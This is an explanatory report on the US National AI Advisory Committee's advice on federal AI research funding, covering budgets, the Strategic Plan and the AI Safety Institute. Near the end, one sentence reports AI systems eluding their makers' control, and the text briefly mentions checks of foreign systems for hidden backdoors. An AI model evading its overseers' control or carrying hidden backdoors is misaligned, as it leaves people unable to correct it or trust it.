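# The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's advice on federal AI research and development funding

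## The committee, its legal duties and the federal AI research budget

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President and the White House on artificial intelligence. Congress created it through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), part of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2021. The Act also set up the National AI Initiative, a program to coordinate AI research, education and training across federal agencies, and a small White House office to support it. Between 2023 and 2025 the committee advised on subjects ranging from policing to schools. Its advice on research funding covered how much the federal government should spend on AI research and what it should fund. The committee cannot award grants or issue rules to agencies, so it depended on others to carry out its funding proposals.

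### From the Act to the first meeting

The Initiative Act was part of the fiscal 2021 defense bill, which Donald Trump vetoed on December 23, 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI research. The House voted to override him on December 28 and the Senate on January 1, 2021, which is the date of approval in the U.S. Code. In a draft report of January 2025 for the incoming Trump administration, NAIAC mistakenly wrote that Trump had signed the Act on December 20, 2019. The drafters probably confused it with the previous year's defense bill, which he signed that day.

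The Commerce Department announced the committee and called for nominations on September 8, 2021, and received 487 by the October deadline. It named the first 27 members on April 14, 2022 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2022), and they first met on May 4. Sources therefore differ on when the committee was founded. HSToday gives September 2021, while the committee's first-year report (NAIAC, 2023) gives April 2022.

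Congress had wanted the committee's first report within a year of the Act, by January 1, 2022. The committee had no members yet on that date, and the report came out in May 2023.

### Who sits on it and how it works

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members and must draw them from universities, companies, nonprofit and civil rights groups, and federal laboratories. The first group included executives from Google, Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker Nvidia, computer scientists from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, chaired the committee. One member, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to take a job at the Commerce Department. The first-year report lists the remaining 26 members. The department added four more in 2024.

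Members serve three-year terms without pay. They cannot be registered lobbyists, they file financial disclosures, and they must withdraw from any matter in which they or their employers have a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applies. The general law on advisory committees, in the U.S. Code (2024), also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing official or "any special interest". These rules matter especially for research money because a federal program that buys computing power for scientists could buy it from some of the companies whose executives sat on the committee.

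Working groups write the committee's drafts. There were five groups in the first year. Each member served on two, except the chair and vice chair, who served on all five. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft led the group on research and development, whose task included "a long-term vision for U.S. investment in AI R&D". The groups heard briefings from agencies and outside experts, then brought their drafts to the full committee for deliberation. The committee published consensus texts, with a notice that they did not necessarily represent every member's complete opinion.

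The committee held three public meetings in its first year. In its second, after its first report, it reorganized its working groups and met in public nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, handles the committee's administration. Congress exempted the committee from the rule that federal advisory committees lapse after two years unless renewed. It therefore still exists in law, although NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings.

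### What Congress asked it to say about research money

The U.S. Code lists thirteen subjects on which Congress requires the committee to advise, and three directly concern research funding. The committee must advise on American competitiveness in AI, including the scale of US research investment compared with other countries, and on "the balance of activities and funding across the Initiative". It must also assess whether the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the executive branch's statement of priorities for federal AI research, is helping to keep the United States in the lead. Another of its duties is to advise on whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues, which gave it a basis for proposals on safety research.

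None of the listed duties requires the committee to specify a funding amount. The duties are also harder to carry out than they look, because comparing countries requires figures for other governments' spending, and judging the balance of funding requires a breakdown by purpose, which federal accounts only partly provide.

The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that supports the Initiative. When the committee delivered its first report, that office had been without a director since August 2022. The committee must also report at least every three years to ten congressional committees, five in each chamber. The two appropriations committees, which write the funding bills, are not included, though Congress named both as recipients of a separate yearly report on Initiative spending that federal officials prepare.

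The Initiative Act requires an Interagency Committee of federal officials to coordinate the Initiative and write the Strategic Plan. In doing so, the committee must "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of universities, states and industry. Officials can meet this duty without changing anything. The general law on advisory committees also requires a reply to public reports from committees that advise the President. Within a year of such a report, the President or a delegate must give Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, but that law does not require the President to adopt any of the advice.

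### How a recommendation becomes money

A federal research budget begins with the President's request, which agencies start preparing more than a year before the money is due. In September 2025, for example, the directors of the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (the White House science office) sent agencies their research priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing came first. Agencies then draft proposals, and the budget office decides what goes into the request. The Interagency Committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget to the budget office each year. This stage is an outside adviser's earliest chance to influence the budget, but officials can reject a proposal by leaving it out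 of the request.

Ranking high on a list of priorities does not guarantee funding. The fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cuts at NIST, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of university research, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 while the government put $5 billion into AI in science, Scientific American reported.

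Congress then acts through two kinds of law. An authorization permits spending on a program up to a stated sum. A later appropriation provides the money, and Congress can set it far below the authorized sum or at zero. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, so the science committees can accept a recommendation that the appropriations committees then decline to fund.

The committee used the law that created it, the Initiative Act, as its example. The act authorized over $1 billion for fiscal 2021, and larger sums in later years, for NIST, NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. "However, these funds were not fully appropriated," NAIAC wrote. NIST still published a framework for managing AI risks, NSF set up 18 research institutes, and a task force planned the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and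 tools for researchers who could not otherwise afford them. The committee blamed the shortage of resources for gaps in other work.

In that example, the shortfall in later years is stronger evidence for the committee's point than the first year's, because Trump had signed the regular fiscal 2021 appropriations on December 27, 2020, five days before the Initiative Act became law. Authorization also did not guarantee steady funding for the research institutes. Congress wrote them into the Act "subject to the availability of funds", and spending on them fell from $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $69 million in the appropriations for 2024, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research.

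The committee wanted the National AI Initiative Office to have at least six permanent employees. For most of its existence, the office had run on three full-time staff borrowed from other agencies. It is part of the White House science office, which Congress typically funds through a single account, generally without dividing the money among specific activities, according to a House Science Committee (2026) briefing for a budget hearing. Even if Congress appropriates the full amount, it may therefore be up to the science office's director whether six people work on AI coordination.

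The first-year report recommended "adequately funding" NIST's AI programs without saying how much would be adequate. Appropriations bills specify dollar amounts, so vague advice like this is harder to connect to them.

Appropriators sometimes give research agencies more than the President requests. The President's request for fiscal 2026 proposed deep cuts to federal research, but ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, saw Congress's final decisions as a sign of continued bipartisan support for it.

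### What the federal government spends on AI research

The official totals come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. It has reported AI research separately since the budget request for fiscal 2020, after an executive order called for a standard way of counting it. The totals include core AI, which covers projects whose main subject is AI, such as machine learning, machine vision or chips designed for neural networks. They also include the AI portion of research that agencies file under other headings, such as robotics, cybersecurity or the management of large data sets.

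The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has the most recent figures. It appeared in May 2026, a year after the budget request it accompanies. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Kind of figure | Core AI | AI portion of other research | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Actual | 1.91 | 1.21 | 3.12 | NITRD |
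| 2024 | Enacted | 1.79 | 1.19 | 2.98 | NITRD |
| 2025 | Requested | 1.95 | 1.36 | 3.32 | NITRD |
| 2024 | Actual | 2.24 | 1.67 | 3.91 | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2025 | Estimated | 2.36 | 1.83 | 4.19 | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2026 | Requested | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.82 | National Science and Technology Council |

Fiscal 2024 appears twice in the table, and the two totals differ by more than $900 million. The newer figures include supplemental appropriations, which the older ones leave out, but those explain only a small part of the gap. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists $158 million of core AI research for 2024 at the Department of Energy alone, and the later edition lists $292 million. The Council's general explanation is that agencies tend to spend more in high-priority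 fields than they first proposed, because they end up funding more projects. A change in what agencies label as AI could also produce such an increase, and the table does not separate the two.

The $4.19 billion figure for 2025 is an estimate of actual spending, while the $2.82 billion figure for 2026 is a request, so the two are not directly comparable. The request itself fell from $3.32 billion for 2025 to $2.82 billion for 2026, or about 15 percent. Congress had settled the 2026 appropriations by the end of January 2026, so the request does not show what agencies received.

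The estimate of AI spending within other research is even less reliable. More than half of it in 2024 came from the National Institutes of Health, which counted 40.3 percent of its research on large-scale data as AI. The agency used the same percentage in 2025 and in the 2026 request, even though the underlying budget in that request was much smaller. The constant share suggests that it applied a formula rather than counting AI spending project by project.

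NITRD describes the accounts on its web page as covering nondefense research, but the totals in the table include the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, which together make up about 23 percent of the 2026 request. The totals also include all AI research, whether or not the Initiative Act authorized it, so a total of $3 billion or $4 billion does not contradict the committee's complaint that Congress underfunded the Act.

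Federal AI research funding is concentrated in a few agencies. In 2024 the National Institutes of Health accounted for about $1.27 billion and NSF for $825 million. NIST, the agency whose AI budget the committee most wanted to raise, accounted for $52 million, a little over 1 percent of the total.

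## The first-year report's research agenda and the 2023 Strategic Plan

The first-year report of May 2023 set three objectives for research and development: more research on how AI works in its social setting, a federal observatory to track AI progress and spending, and the National AI Research Resource. The committee put a fourth research proposal, for an institute shared with allied countries, in its chapter on international cooperation. Of the four, only the institute had a dollar figure. The White House issued a new edition of the Strategic Plan in the same month.

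### Research on AI in its social setting

The first objective concerned sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people, institutions and setting around it. An engineer testing a hospital's AI system might measure how often it detects a disease, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether nurses trust its alerts, how it changes their work and which patients it serves badly. NAIAC's list of methods included interviews, long-term observation, audits, case studies, historical research and the analysis of usage logs. Researchers taking this approach also ask whether AI is the right tool for a problem.

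The committee argued that nobody can predict a system's effects from its technical properties alone. Developers who ignore where a system will be used risk building one that fails because it fits poorly with how people work or repeats old patterns of discrimination. The committee therefore presented this research as part of American leadership in AI as well as a safeguard. It added that Congress and the agencies were slow to understand AI's effects on society and needed such research to make policy.

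NAIAC offered little evidence that sociotechnical research improves results. It wrote that early research had shown "significantly more positive outcomes" for users, affected communities and developers. It cited an article by Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum on the ethics of handing tasks from people to machines, Safiya Noble's book on bias in search engines, and Karen Levy's book on the electronic monitoring of truck drivers. These works describe harms or offer ways to analyze them, but none compares systems built with sociotechnical research to systems built without it. The basic case for such research does not depend on that comparison, because if a system's effects vary with its setting, laboratory tests alone will miss some of them.

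The committee also complained that the government "lacks a system to identify sociotechnical research in public AI funding" and that officials could not tell where such research was taking place or how much they were spending on it. NAIAC based this on testimony from panelists at its October 2022 meeting and did not attempt its own count.

This gap weakened the committee's main request, for "broad, substantial investments". The committee gave no current level of spending, no target and no deadline, so an agency could have claimed to comply by relabeling grants it already made. Elsewhere in the report, the committee named a specific increase of at least $4.45 million for civil rights enforcement at the Justice Department, because the department had already put that figure in a budget request. It cited no such request for sociotechnical research.

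NAIAC divided the work among three bodies. It asked NSF to fund basic and applied research on methods, and to support community organizations and underrepresented groups as well as universities. It also hoped that a Trustworthy AI Research Institute, which NSF was about to announce, would study AI's benefits and harms in high-impact sectors. Because the announcement was already close, the institute's creation cannot count as a result of the report. Other suggestions in this part were for the government as a whole:

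- study AI applications that influence human behavior, whether or not their makers intended it
- ask researchers to include a section on social risks and alternatives in relevant reports
- offer prizes, career grants and best-paper awards for sociotechnical work

The committee wanted the National AI Initiative Office to support research on AI governance. The research would cover how to hold developers accountable, how to test systems for safety, and how findings about AI in use should shape laws and agency rules. The risks to study ranged from civil rights violations to "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival. In 2023 the office was short of staff and had no director, which made it a poor fit for a new research program.

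NAIAC gave NIST the most concrete task. It asked the agency to develop "clear, specific, repeatable metrics and testing methodologies" that account for social effects, along with standard reference data, and to make them easy for organizations to use. Peer-reviewed results would then inform voluntary standards. NIST already did this kind of work in the AI programs for which the committee wanted more funding.

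### The observatory and the gaps in spending data

The second objective was an AI Research and Innovation Observatory (AIRIO), a federal body that would track AI progress worldwide and federal spending on AI. NAIAC argued that officials were making investment decisions without an up-to-date picture of what AI could do, where it was underused and which research areas were promising. It called the observatory's three functions "measure, analyze, and inform".

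Measurement required filling gaps in the government's own records. The committee said there was too little information on federal AI research funding, the government's use of AI, agencies' AI priorities, the size and maturity of different parts of federally funded research, and AI's environmental impact. It said the funding data were poor because agencies had no common labels for AI research and often left out AI work that was part of a project on something else.

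An agency's AI spending total can vary widely depending on how it labels grants. Suppose an agency has $10 million of grants tagged as AI and $30 million of other grants that use AI, such as a biology project that sorts images with machine learning. Its AI total is $10 million if it counts only the tagged grants and $40 million if it counts every grant that uses AI. If it estimates that AI accounts for a quarter of the cost of the untagged grants and counts only that share of them, the total is $17.5 million.

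An agency that switched from the narrowest rule to the broadest would appear to quadruple its AI spending without making any new grants. The rule also affects how balanced the spending looks across types of research. If $2 million of the tagged grants in this example went to sociotechnical research, they would make up 20 percent of the smaller total but only 5 percent of the larger one.

The committee somewhat overstated the lack of data. NITRD was already publishing yearly totals that included the AI portion of other research, and NAIAC acknowledged its "useful efforts" in a footnote. The better criticism is that these estimates can be crude, like the fixed percentage that the National Institutes of Health used. Common labels would have helped with that, and would also have let officials count sociotechnical research if one of the labels covered it.

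The observatory's second function, analysis, would have combined federal data with the work of outside groups. NAIAC pointed to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the 2022 index, belonged to the working group on research. In a personal statement in the first-year report, Clark wrote, "You can't manage what you can't measure." The committee thought a federal body could add the government's authority and a broader view. The observatory would have looked for neglected research areas, both technical and sociotechnical, and areas where AI could do good but few people were working.

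The observatory's third function was to get this information to the people who make funding decisions. Expert panels and individual agencies set most research priorities, and the committee thought they needed a shared view of the whole field. The committee also wanted the observatory to identify which "interventions" speed up progress in neglected areas and to keep a library of them. Officials would try out ideas in test environments, using real or simulated data and different regulatory requirements.

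This was the most ambitious and least developed part of the proposal. Spending records show where money went, but not whether a grant program sped up a field. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the field with a similar one that did not get the money. The committee mentioned monitoring pilot projects but did not explain how the observatory would make such comparisons.

NAIAC left open where to house the observatory, suggesting NSF, the National AI Research Resource or somewhere else. The research resource did not exist yet. NSF had experience with research grants, but it would have been assessing a field in which it was one of the largest federal funders. The committee proposed no budget or staff for the observatory. It also did not propose any power to make agencies use common labels, so the observatory would have depended on their cooperation.

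The observatory was to publish its findings at least every three years, and ideally more often. Because Congress appropriates money every year, it could pass three budgets between reports at the minimum pace. The committee also said AI breakthroughs were accelerating, which would make a three-year-old assessment even less useful.

### A research institute with allied countries

The Multilateral AI Research Institute would have linked universities and national laboratories in several countries, with at least one physical center in the United States. NAIAC wanted NSF to lead it, the State Department to handle the diplomacy and the Energy Department to help with the research. The committee suggested nine allies as founding members: Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. The institute would also have worked with the European Union and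 given emerging economies a way to take part.

The committee cited earlier proposals for the idea from Stanford and from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal commission. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, served on NAIAC's working group on international cooperation.

This proposal was much closer to something Congress could put in a bill, because NAIAC asked for at least $60 million over five years and named the agency that should receive it. That is an average of $12 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of what NSF spent on AI research in fiscal 2024. The committee believed NSF could set up the institute under its existing powers but still wanted Congress to authorize it formally.

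### Did the committee influence the Strategic Plan?

The Initiative Act directed the officials who write the Strategic Plan to consider NAIAC's recommendations. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) never mentions the committee in its main text. A note on the plan's origins credits an evaluation of the 2019 edition by the administration and federal agencies, along with public responses to a request for information.

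The first-year report shows no contribution either. NAIAC listed the speakers and topics at its public meetings, and none of the topics was the plan. The report's research chapter does not discuss the plan, even though Congress had asked the committee to assess it. But the working groups also heard from the White House and NSF in briefings outside the public meetings, so members may have discussed the plan there.

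The timing left the committee some room to influence the plan, but not much. The White House science office asked for public comments in February 2022, about two months before the Commerce Department named NAIAC's members. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the office received more than 60 replies, most of which raised either the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI or its safety and security. Officials therefore had reason to stress these subjects without any advice from the committee. But they were still working on the text in spring 2023, since its endnotes include a web page retrieved on April 18. By then the committee had been meeting for almost a year, and its members could have passed on ideas informally.

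The committee and the plan also shared some staff. NIST, which administers the committee, supplied 10 of the plan's 27 writers. NAIAC thanked two of them, Elham Tabassi and Mary Theofanos, for supporting its work. They could have passed ideas in either direction, but neither document reports that they did.

The report and the plan are most alike on societal research, the subject of the plan's Strategy 3. The National Science and Technology Council called for research on how AI changes organizations and professions, and on how communities can take part in decisions about it. It gave the example of explaining an AI system's output, where engineers can work on the technical side but a useful explanation also depends on who needs it and in what setting. The Council wanted researchers to compare the effects of using AI with those of not using it, much as NAIAC wanted them to ask whether AI was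 the right tool.

A simpler explanation for this similarity is that Strategy 3 had been in the plan since 2016, six years before the committee first met. Unlike the committee's research agenda, the plan does not propose counting sociotechnical spending or divide the work among NSF, the Initiative Office and NIST. The committee's agenda does not include the Council's idea of exploring review boards that could steer researchers away from questions likely to cause harm without clear benefit.

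Strategy 6, on measurement, also dates from 2016. In the 2023 edition, the National Science and Technology Council warned that work on AI standards had outpaced the development of new tests, especially tests of trustworthiness. It wanted evaluations to cover social effects and to reflect how people use a system. For an AI system that helps maintain equipment, for example, repair times and the share of time the equipment is available are more informative than the accuracy of the system's predictions. NAIAC had also asked for evaluation in real settings. Both groups drew on the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023, and both had help from NIST staff, so they could have reached similar conclusions separately.

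The committee's influence is most likely to appear in Strategy 9, on international research, which was the only new strategy in 2023. The National Science and Technology Council suggested issuing joint calls for research proposals with other countries and sharing research and computing facilities. It did not mention the Multilateral AI Research Institute. Both the report and the plan describe existing cooperation with Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which explains much of what they have in common.

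Shared themes are weak evidence of influence, because many people in AI policy were discussing the same subjects in 2023. A distinctive proposal in both texts would be stronger evidence, but the plan includes none of the obvious candidates: the observatory, the tracking of sociotechnical research funds and the multilateral institute.

The plan depends on the kind of data the observatory was supposed to improve. Its first measure of progress is the "level of investment in AI R&D", and the National Science and Technology Council planned to take the data for this partly from NITRD's yearly budget supplement. Other measures include the number of scholarships, federally supported testbeds and users of the National AI Research Resource. None of these measures covers spending on societal research, so agencies could do well on all of them while neglecting Strategy 3.

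In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for comments on a new Strategic Plan. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the new edition as forthcoming and said it should prioritize research on making AI systems more understandable, controllable and robust.

### The reception of the research proposals

The first objections to the first-year report came from four committee members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, who added a separate statement to it. They supported many of its recommendations but thought it lacked a firm foundation in civil and human rights. They had wanted the committee to base its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022. They wrote in NAIAC's addenda that the report's references to the Blueprint were "insufficient".

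In their statement, the four members called for new ways to hold AI developers accountable, such as public interest audits and impact assessments, and for Congress to pass laws, starting with data privacy. On this view, research into AI's harms is not enough unless someone has the power to act on the findings. The four did not dispute the research proposals or ask for a different amount of money. Haven and O'Sullivan had served on the working group on research, and Haven ran Data & Society, an institute that does social research on technology. The four also urged the committee to show the public where its members disagreed, which its consensus texts did not do.

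A year later, NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) listed nine committee proposals that the Biden administration had adopted. It paired each proposal with a government action, usually a passage from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Of the three objectives in the research chapter, the list included the National AI Research Resource but not sociotechnical research or the observatory.

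The committee was generous in deciding what counted as adoption. It included the Multilateral AI Research Institute in an entry on international cooperation, but the passage it quoted from the executive order is about an international framework for managing AI's risks and benefits, and mentions neither a research institute nor the $60 million. NAIAC also gave the four members' statement its own entry, citing the order's commitments to civil rights and workers' rights, but the members had asked for legislation, which an executive order cannot provide. The entry is more convincing on impact assessments, because a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office required agencies to assess AI systems that affect people's rights or safety.

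The committee had good reason to claim success where it could, but even with such loose matching, it evidently found no action close enough to either of the two omitted proposals. The list stops in May 2024, so the proposals may have been adopted later.

The committee continued only part of this agenda. It raised the observatory again in its advice on the AI Safety Institute. In its plans for the spring and summer of 2024, NAIAC assigned one working group to study how to measure AI's effects on society and the economy, and another to explore measures of well-being beyond economic output. The plans did not repeat the request for sociotechnical research funding.

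## Funding for AI measurement and safety research

Between May 2023 and January 2025, the committee asked four times for funding to test AI systems, but it never said how much was needed. The requests were at first for NIST's AI programs and later also for the AI Safety Institute, which NIST launched in November 2023 to develop ways of testing AI.

### What measurement research produces

Measurement science is research into how to measure things reliably. Suppose two companies test how often their chatbots give wrong medical advice. If each uses its own questions and grading rules, one might report errors in 5 percent of answers and the other in 15 percent, and nobody could tell whether the first chatbot was better or its test was easier. Measurement researchers would give both companies the same questions and a written method for asking and grading them, so that anyone who repeated the test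 would get about the same error rate. They would also have to check whether that rate predicts what happens when patients use the chatbot, which is usually harder.

The field had few tools for measuring AI safety in 2024. After two expert panels that March, NAIAC wrote in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, had no agreed best practices and no standards for documenting or disclosing results. Researchers had also studied alignment, or whether a system's outputs match its designers' intent, at length but had trouble measuring it.

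NAIAC supported using federal money because some of the work was too sensitive to leave to volunteers and because President Biden's October 2023 executive order had set tight deadlines for guidance that only the institute could produce. The committee also valued NIST's independence. There is an economic case too, which the committee did not spell out. A company that pays for a public test shares the benefit with its competitors, and if it designs the test for its own product, it has a reason to make the test easy.

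In January 2025 the committee added that without safety benchmarks the AI market "will struggle due to lack of trust by investors and end users". It offered no evidence for this, and on the next page it cited about $290 billion of venture capital investment in AI over five years when good benchmarks barely existed, which suggests investors were willing to fund AI without them. The argument is more plausible for buyers such as hospitals and banks, which have to answer for an AI system's mistakes.

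### Four requests for the same money

In its first-year report of May 2023, NAIAC called NIST "underfunded", especially its Trustworthy and Responsible AI Program. The committee wanted money for testbeds (controlled settings in which researchers compare AI systems), more work on standards, and technical and sociotechnical staff. It also wanted NIST to teach businesses and foreign governments to use its AI Risk Management Framework. The committee praised the framework, which NIST had produced despite the shortfall. This praise could have slightly weakened the request, because an appropriator could conclude that NIST had managed well enough without more money.

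By December 2023 the institute had been set up, and NAIAC's *Recommendation* (2023) called for "hard funding", a term the committee did not define, to pay for full-time researchers, computing and support staff so that the institute could do original research and award grants. The committee worried that the institute would rely too heavily on its consortium, a group of volunteer partners from universities, nonprofits and companies, including some from the industry whose products the institute would test. NAIAC thought the partners' work was valuable but did not want sensitive or critical projects to depend on them alone.

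The committee also suggested many projects for the institute, including standards for authenticating AI-generated content, a framework for AI audits, a test bed for sharing information about harmful incidents, and a new version of the observatory from the first-year report, with a rotating group of outside experts. It did not estimate the cost of any of them.

In May 2024 the committee widened the request, asking for "substantial funding" through NIST, the institute, NSF, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies to measure AI risks, both in general and in particular uses. It called sociotechnical testing the most neglected part of this work. Involving the large research agencies made sense, since their AI budgets were many times NIST's. But it also made the outcome harder to trace, because extra safety grants at NSF or the National Institutes of Health are reported within much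 larger totals and are not as easy to find as an appropriation for a named institute.

NAIAC made its fourth request in the January 2025 draft for the incoming Trump administration, asking the government to "authorize and increase funding" for NIST and the institute. Authorization mattered because Congress had not written the institute into law, so a new Commerce Secretary could reshape or close it. The committee put the institute's budget at about $10 million and said the institute needed more capacity and the ability to hire people with scarce skills. It presented safety research as a way to strengthen American leadership and innovation. Unlike the May 2024 request, this one did not mention bias or sociotechnical testing.

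### How much would have been enough?

The committee cited other organizations' budgets instead of proposing a figure for the institute. The most direct comparison was with Britain, which had announced an "initial investment" of £100 million, or about $125 million at the time, in its own safety institute. An initial investment can cover several years, so it is not equivalent to an annual appropriation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a better comparison, from an Associated Press report. The American institute's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

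The National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose funding the committee put at about $100 million, is the closest match to the institute NAIAC had in mind. Both would employ their own scientists and need powerful computers to study one broad field. But $100 million would have been almost twice what all of NIST spent on AI research in fiscal 2024, and appropriators would have wanted to know why a new body needed so much so soon.

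The health research agency ARPA-H is a poor comparison for the institute because it pays outside teams to develop medical technology, and the cost of that work is almost no guide to the cost of testing AI models. NAIAC put ARPA-H's annual budget at $2.6 billion, or 260 times what the institute was receiving in January 2025.

The committee also cited the National Institutes of Health, which it said spent 83 percent of its budget on outside grants, 11 percent on its own researchers and 6 percent on administration. With a $10 million budget, that split would leave the institute $1.1 million for its own researchers. This conflicts with the recommendation's main point, that the institute itself should lead the core research.

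The January 2025 draft's comparison with venture capital is even weaker. Private investors put $290 billion into AI companies because they hoped for a profit, and the amount does not show what a government testing program should cost.

A rough cost estimate would have strengthened the committee's case. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million covers 40 people for a year, with nothing left for computing, grants or support staff. The committee could have listed the tests it wanted and estimated the people and computing each one required, giving appropriators a total they could debate. Several of its members ran AI research groups and knew what such work costs.

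### Was safety research neglected?

The May 2024 document includes two statistics on neglect. The first is that safety work made up only 2 percent of AI research worldwide. NAIAC took the figure from an April 2024 article by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which described safety research as growing but still a "drop in the bucket."

The 2 percent figure is a share of published studies, so it does not measure funding or the number of researchers, and it omits work that AI companies do not publish. It also depends on the definition of safety. The committee included bias and discrimination in its definition but did not say whether the Georgetown researchers had done the same. If they used a narrower definition, the figure understates the share of research that the committee would count as safety. Safety research could also be growing quickly even if its share is small.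 For example, if it doubled while the rest of the field tripled, its share would fall.

The second statistic is that 86 percent of generative AI evaluations tested what a system could do, leaving few that examined how people interact with it or how it affects society. For this figure, NAIAC cited an October 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and a statement to its March panel by William Isaac of Google DeepMind. Isaac co-wrote the paper, so the two sources are not independent.

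Counting evaluations gives a quick automated test as much weight as a year-long study of how nurses use a system. Capability tests are cheaper to design and rerun, so they would probably outnumber other kinds even if funders divided their money evenly. The count also covers only generative AI, while the committee wanted tests of simpler decision systems too. It is still useful evidence of what developers and officials could learn from existing tests in 2023.

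Both counts are more than two years old, and AI research has changed too much since then for them to describe the field in 2026. Even in 2024, Congress could not have used either one to decide how much to appropriate. The 2 percent figure supported requests for more safety research of every kind, and the 86 percent figure supported spending a larger share of the money on sociotechnical tests.

### A broad or a narrow definition of AI safety

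The institute's funding needs depended partly on how "safety" was defined. The committee's definition covered weak and powerful AI systems, near-term and long-term risks, and harms ranging from discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It included technical failures, such as a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin. It also included cases where a system works as designed but people trust it too much or misuse it, as when criminals use a language model to write phishing messages.

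The committee borrowed this approach from older kinds of safety engineering. It cited the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, whose causes included management and bureaucracy as well as equipment. NAIAC also quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who share its view that testing only the model cannot establish whether it is safe.

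The institute's small budget is a good reason to narrow its job. Forty people cannot develop tests for hiring software, medical chatbots, cyberattacks and biological weapons at once. Federal officials also have access to classified information about weapons that most universities lack, but researchers don't need it to study bias in hiring software. On this view, the institute should do the work that others cannot, and NSF should fund much of the rest.

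The government has since moved in this direction. NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the institute's current name and limits its national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page does not mention discrimination or effects on society. It adds jobs that the committee had not emphasized, such as assessing Chinese and other foreign systems for hidden backdoors and tracking international competition.

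The committee's definition soundly describes what the whole government should study. It was less suitable as a mission for the institute, which is how the committee used it in its first recommendation of May 2024. But under the narrower mission, the institute no longer has a clear duty to develop the sociotechnical tests that the committee found most lacking, and no other agency has clearly taken on that work.

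The committee wrote at the time that the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI was "for now, largely speculative", a judgment that has aged badly. By September 2026, according to ABC News, alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control had led President Trump to ask the leading companies for a voluntary safety pact. This strengthens the case for spending scarce money on severe risks first.

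### What the committee counted as implementation

In its May 2024 year-two report, NAIAC summarized its December 2023 recommendation as urging the government to set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. It added that the recommendation "has now been implemented by the White House." But NIST had launched the institute in November 2023, a month before the committee issued the recommendation.

In its recommendation, the committee assumed that the institute already existed. It first asked that the institute be "sufficiently resourced", which the summary omits. The committee evidently did not think the government had met that request, because it asked for substantial funding for the institute in the same month and for a "significant increase" in its budget eight months later. The note is accurate only in the sense that an institute existed. Members might have informally suggested an institute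 to officials before the launch, but the note does not claim this.

### What Congress provided

The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIST's funding by 43 percent, or about $628 million, to $831.9 million (NIST, 2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the President's budget outline proposed maintaining funding for AI research, so the cut might have spared NIST's AI programs.

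Congress rejected the cut and gave NIST $1.85 billion, an increase of $392 million over 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show that funding for its own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The increase came from $405.3 million for outside and community projects chosen by members of Congress.

Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million on the institute. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a group of House members treated the $10 million as part of the $55 million. NIST had already spent $52 million on AI research in fiscal 2024, so its guaranteed AI funding had hardly grown in two years, and inflation probably offset the increase. The institute's maximum equaled the budget that the committee had called inadequate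 in January 2025.

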